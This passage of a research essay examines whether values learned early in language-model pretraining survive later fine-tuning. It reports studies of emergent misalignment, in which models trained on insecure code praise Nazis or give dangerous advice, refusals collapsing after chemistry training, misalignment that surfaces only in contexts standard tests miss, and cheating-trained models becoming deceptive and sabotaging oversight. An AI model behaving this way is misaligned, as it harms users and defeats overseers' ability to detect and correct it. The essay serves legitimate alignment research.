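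In another experiment, post-training on music continued until the models stopped improving. Models with and without early exposure then did almost equally well, so testing before release would have given a developer no reason to prefer either. The difference appeared only after further training on chemistry. The models with early exposure had seen more music in total, so the experiment that kept total exposure fixed is better evidence about timing. Early exposure also helped when post-training taught models to follow instructions, and in models with one billion parameters.

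The models were all trained on the same amount of music text, so the amount cannot explain why some retained it better. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of learning about music first, because the early share of that text was scattered among web pages throughout pretraining. The benefit may come from learning about music alongside everything else. A model trained on all its music text in the first tenth of pretraining might forget it as completely as GPT-2 forgot German.

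### Features that later training leaves alone

Feng and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network that learns three groups of features. Some features work the same way in every task. Others are shared between tasks that use them differently, so learning one task disturbs another. The third group, specialised features, is active only in the target data, here the texts about music.

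In a two-layer network, a feature grows at a rate proportional to its current strength, as in the model with two pathways. If pretraining never activates a feature specialised for music, that feature therefore stays at zero, and post-training cannot make it grow. The network then has to learn music by altering features that chemistry also uses, so later training on chemistry overwrites what it learned about music.

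Even a little music in pretraining can prevent this:

effective strength in pretraining = share of target data × strength in target data

If a feature has a strength of 40 in the music data and music makes up 1 percent of pretraining, its effective strength is 0.4. If pretraining lasts long enough for the network to learn features of that strength, it enters post-training with a specialised feature it can build on. Chemistry data never activates the feature, so the gradient from that data doesn't change it.

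Real networks start with small random weights instead of exact zeros, so they could probably still develop specialised features late, but more slowly. The proof also covers only a simple network with neatly separated features, but it does explain why the benefit does not appear until later training begins.

Reduced overfitting may be another reason. In pretraining, a small specialised dataset makes up only a small part of each batch, and the general text around it discourages memorisation even when the model sees the data dozens of times. A model trained only on that dataset soon begins to overfit. Mixing works less well for very small datasets, which can do better when added later in pretraining.

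Data replay during post-training, with web text making up 1 percent of the mixture, also improved retention, as did dropout during post-training. Combining these methods with early exposure gave the best results, although replay improved retention less in the larger models.

If values behaved like these features, early exposure would protect them only from unrelated later training. A model that had learned honesty early should stay honest when later trained on chemistry. Examples that rewarded lying would activate the same features as the early examples of honesty, so they could still change them. A bad value learned early would also survive unrelated training, but training aimed at it could still correct it, so early learning would make values durable without creating a critical period.

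### Values after further training on chemistry

Minder and colleagues ran a similar test on the models they had given moral reflections early or late in pretraining. After post-training, they trained each model on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models then did worse on questions about the constitution and on moral dilemmas, but those given reflections from the start remained the best on both.

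The early model kept its lead over the late one on the dilemmas, but this does not show that the early values were harder to forget. The early model started well ahead, so it would have stayed ahead even if both had lost the same amount. For the early values to count as more durable, the early model would have to lose less than a late model that started from the same score.

Refusals were much more fragile. In one test, the models complied with about 2 percent of harmful requests before the chemistry training and 20 to 60 percent afterwards. Early reflections gave no clear protection. Adding 3,000 safety examples from post-training to the chemistry data kept compliance at about 2 percent. This small replay also prevented most of the decline in values in every model. Continued exposure to the first language had likewise preserved it in the models that learned two.

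Minder and colleagues also interfered directly with the mechanisms behind the models' refusals. Refusals broke down in every model, but the early models kept their lead in values. They conclude that values lie deeper than refusals. This seems plausible, though the same caution about a lasting lead applies.

Tice and colleagues report that the effects of their documents about AI behaviour also persisted when they trained the models further on harmless material. But documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow examples of bad conduct starts to behave badly in many unrelated situations. This roughly fits the theory of specialised features, because this later training directly opposes the early value.

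### How little training reverses bad behaviour

Researchers can also test correction by creating emergent misalignment and then trying to undo it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure computer code without warning the user might also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how researchers produced this behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained the model on good examples.

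Training on only 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, a single ambiguous case. Training on the same number of correct answers about health, an unrelated subject, reduced them to 0.5 percent. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original levels after six times as much training. The researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

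They also found patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that controlled the bad behaviour. The strongest was most active on text in which morally dubious characters speak. They suggest that the model had learned such characters in pretraining, and that training on insecure code made one of them more prominent. If so, the correction may have suppressed the character without removing it. In a separate experiment that mixed good and bad training examples, this pattern became more active when only 5 percent were bad, while ordinary tests still found no misalignment.

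A reversal can also look faster and more permanent than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Forty good examples seemed to correct the model, which then stayed well behaved despite the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, much of the rapid correction disappeared, and the corrected model could become misaligned again. Their model and data differed from those in the GPT-4o experiment, so that result may not have the same flaw.

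Bad behaviour can also survive in situations that standard tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the questions resembled the original coding data, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for ordinary questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

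That remainder is small, and most of the correction clearly worked. Mixing good and bad examples in training hid more misalignment. In models trained on a mixture with 90 percent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 25 percent when the questions resembled the coding data. A developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have missed nearly all of the misalignment.

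*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of 12 open models consistently developed emergent misalignment, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases, stopping the training early prevented it while preserving over 90 percent of the model's performance on the intended task.

### Reinforcement learning after alignment

Many developers follow alignment training with a long period of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other tasks that a program can check. Minder and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues as showing that reinforcement learning can erode alignment, but they did not test whether their own models' early values would survive it. Tice and colleagues did not include this kind of reinforcement learning in their post-training either.

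*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) offers more reassuring evidence from four models compared before and after training on new tasks. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers improved accuracy and changed alignment much less than imitation of example answers did. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives, whereas imitation can push it towards quite different ones.

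The behaviour that training rewards probably matters as well. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained to cheat on programming problems also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Training that rewards a model only for solving the problem does not teach it to cheat. However, these results concern changes during later training and do not compare values learned early with values learned late.

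Reinforcement learning does not reliably correct bad behaviour either. Dubiński and colleagues note that when MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained an already misaligned model with rewards based on human preferences, it still misbehaved in some contexts.

### Whether bad values would last as long as good ones

None of the proposed mechanisms favours good values. The compression argument depends on the amount of text, whatever its moral content, and specialised features would protect cruelty during later training on chemistry as well as they protect kindness. If a model learned cruelty and kindness in the same way and then had the same later training, we should expect them to last about equally well.

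Developers train against the bad behaviour they know about, whereas the later training that good values go through is mostly on unrelated material. A known bad value should therefore usually be easier to remove in practice than a good one. A bad value that nobody has noticed would be as likely to persist as a good one, especially if it affects behaviour only in unusual situations.

Early bad data did lasting harm in a tiny model but not in a large one, so the direct evidence is mixed. The quick correction of GPT-4o is weak evidence that values learned early can be corrected, because that model had already learned good behaviour when it was trained on the insecure code. The good examples may have revived that behaviour, much as the speech recognisers relearned a lost language. A model that had absorbed a bad value from the start of pretraining would have no earlier good behaviour to revive.

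A sliding-window experiment would be most useful if it also taught kindness to some copies of a model and cruelty to others, using equal amounts of similar text. All the copies would then train on unrelated material before being corrected towards the opposite value. The researchers would count how many examples each correction took, and how many it took to bring the old value back. If cruelty taught early took many more examples to correct than cruelty taught late, at the same learning rate and from the same starting score, that would be evidence of a sensitive period. If kindness taught early was equally hard to reverse, the extra durability would come from the timing rather than the content of the value.
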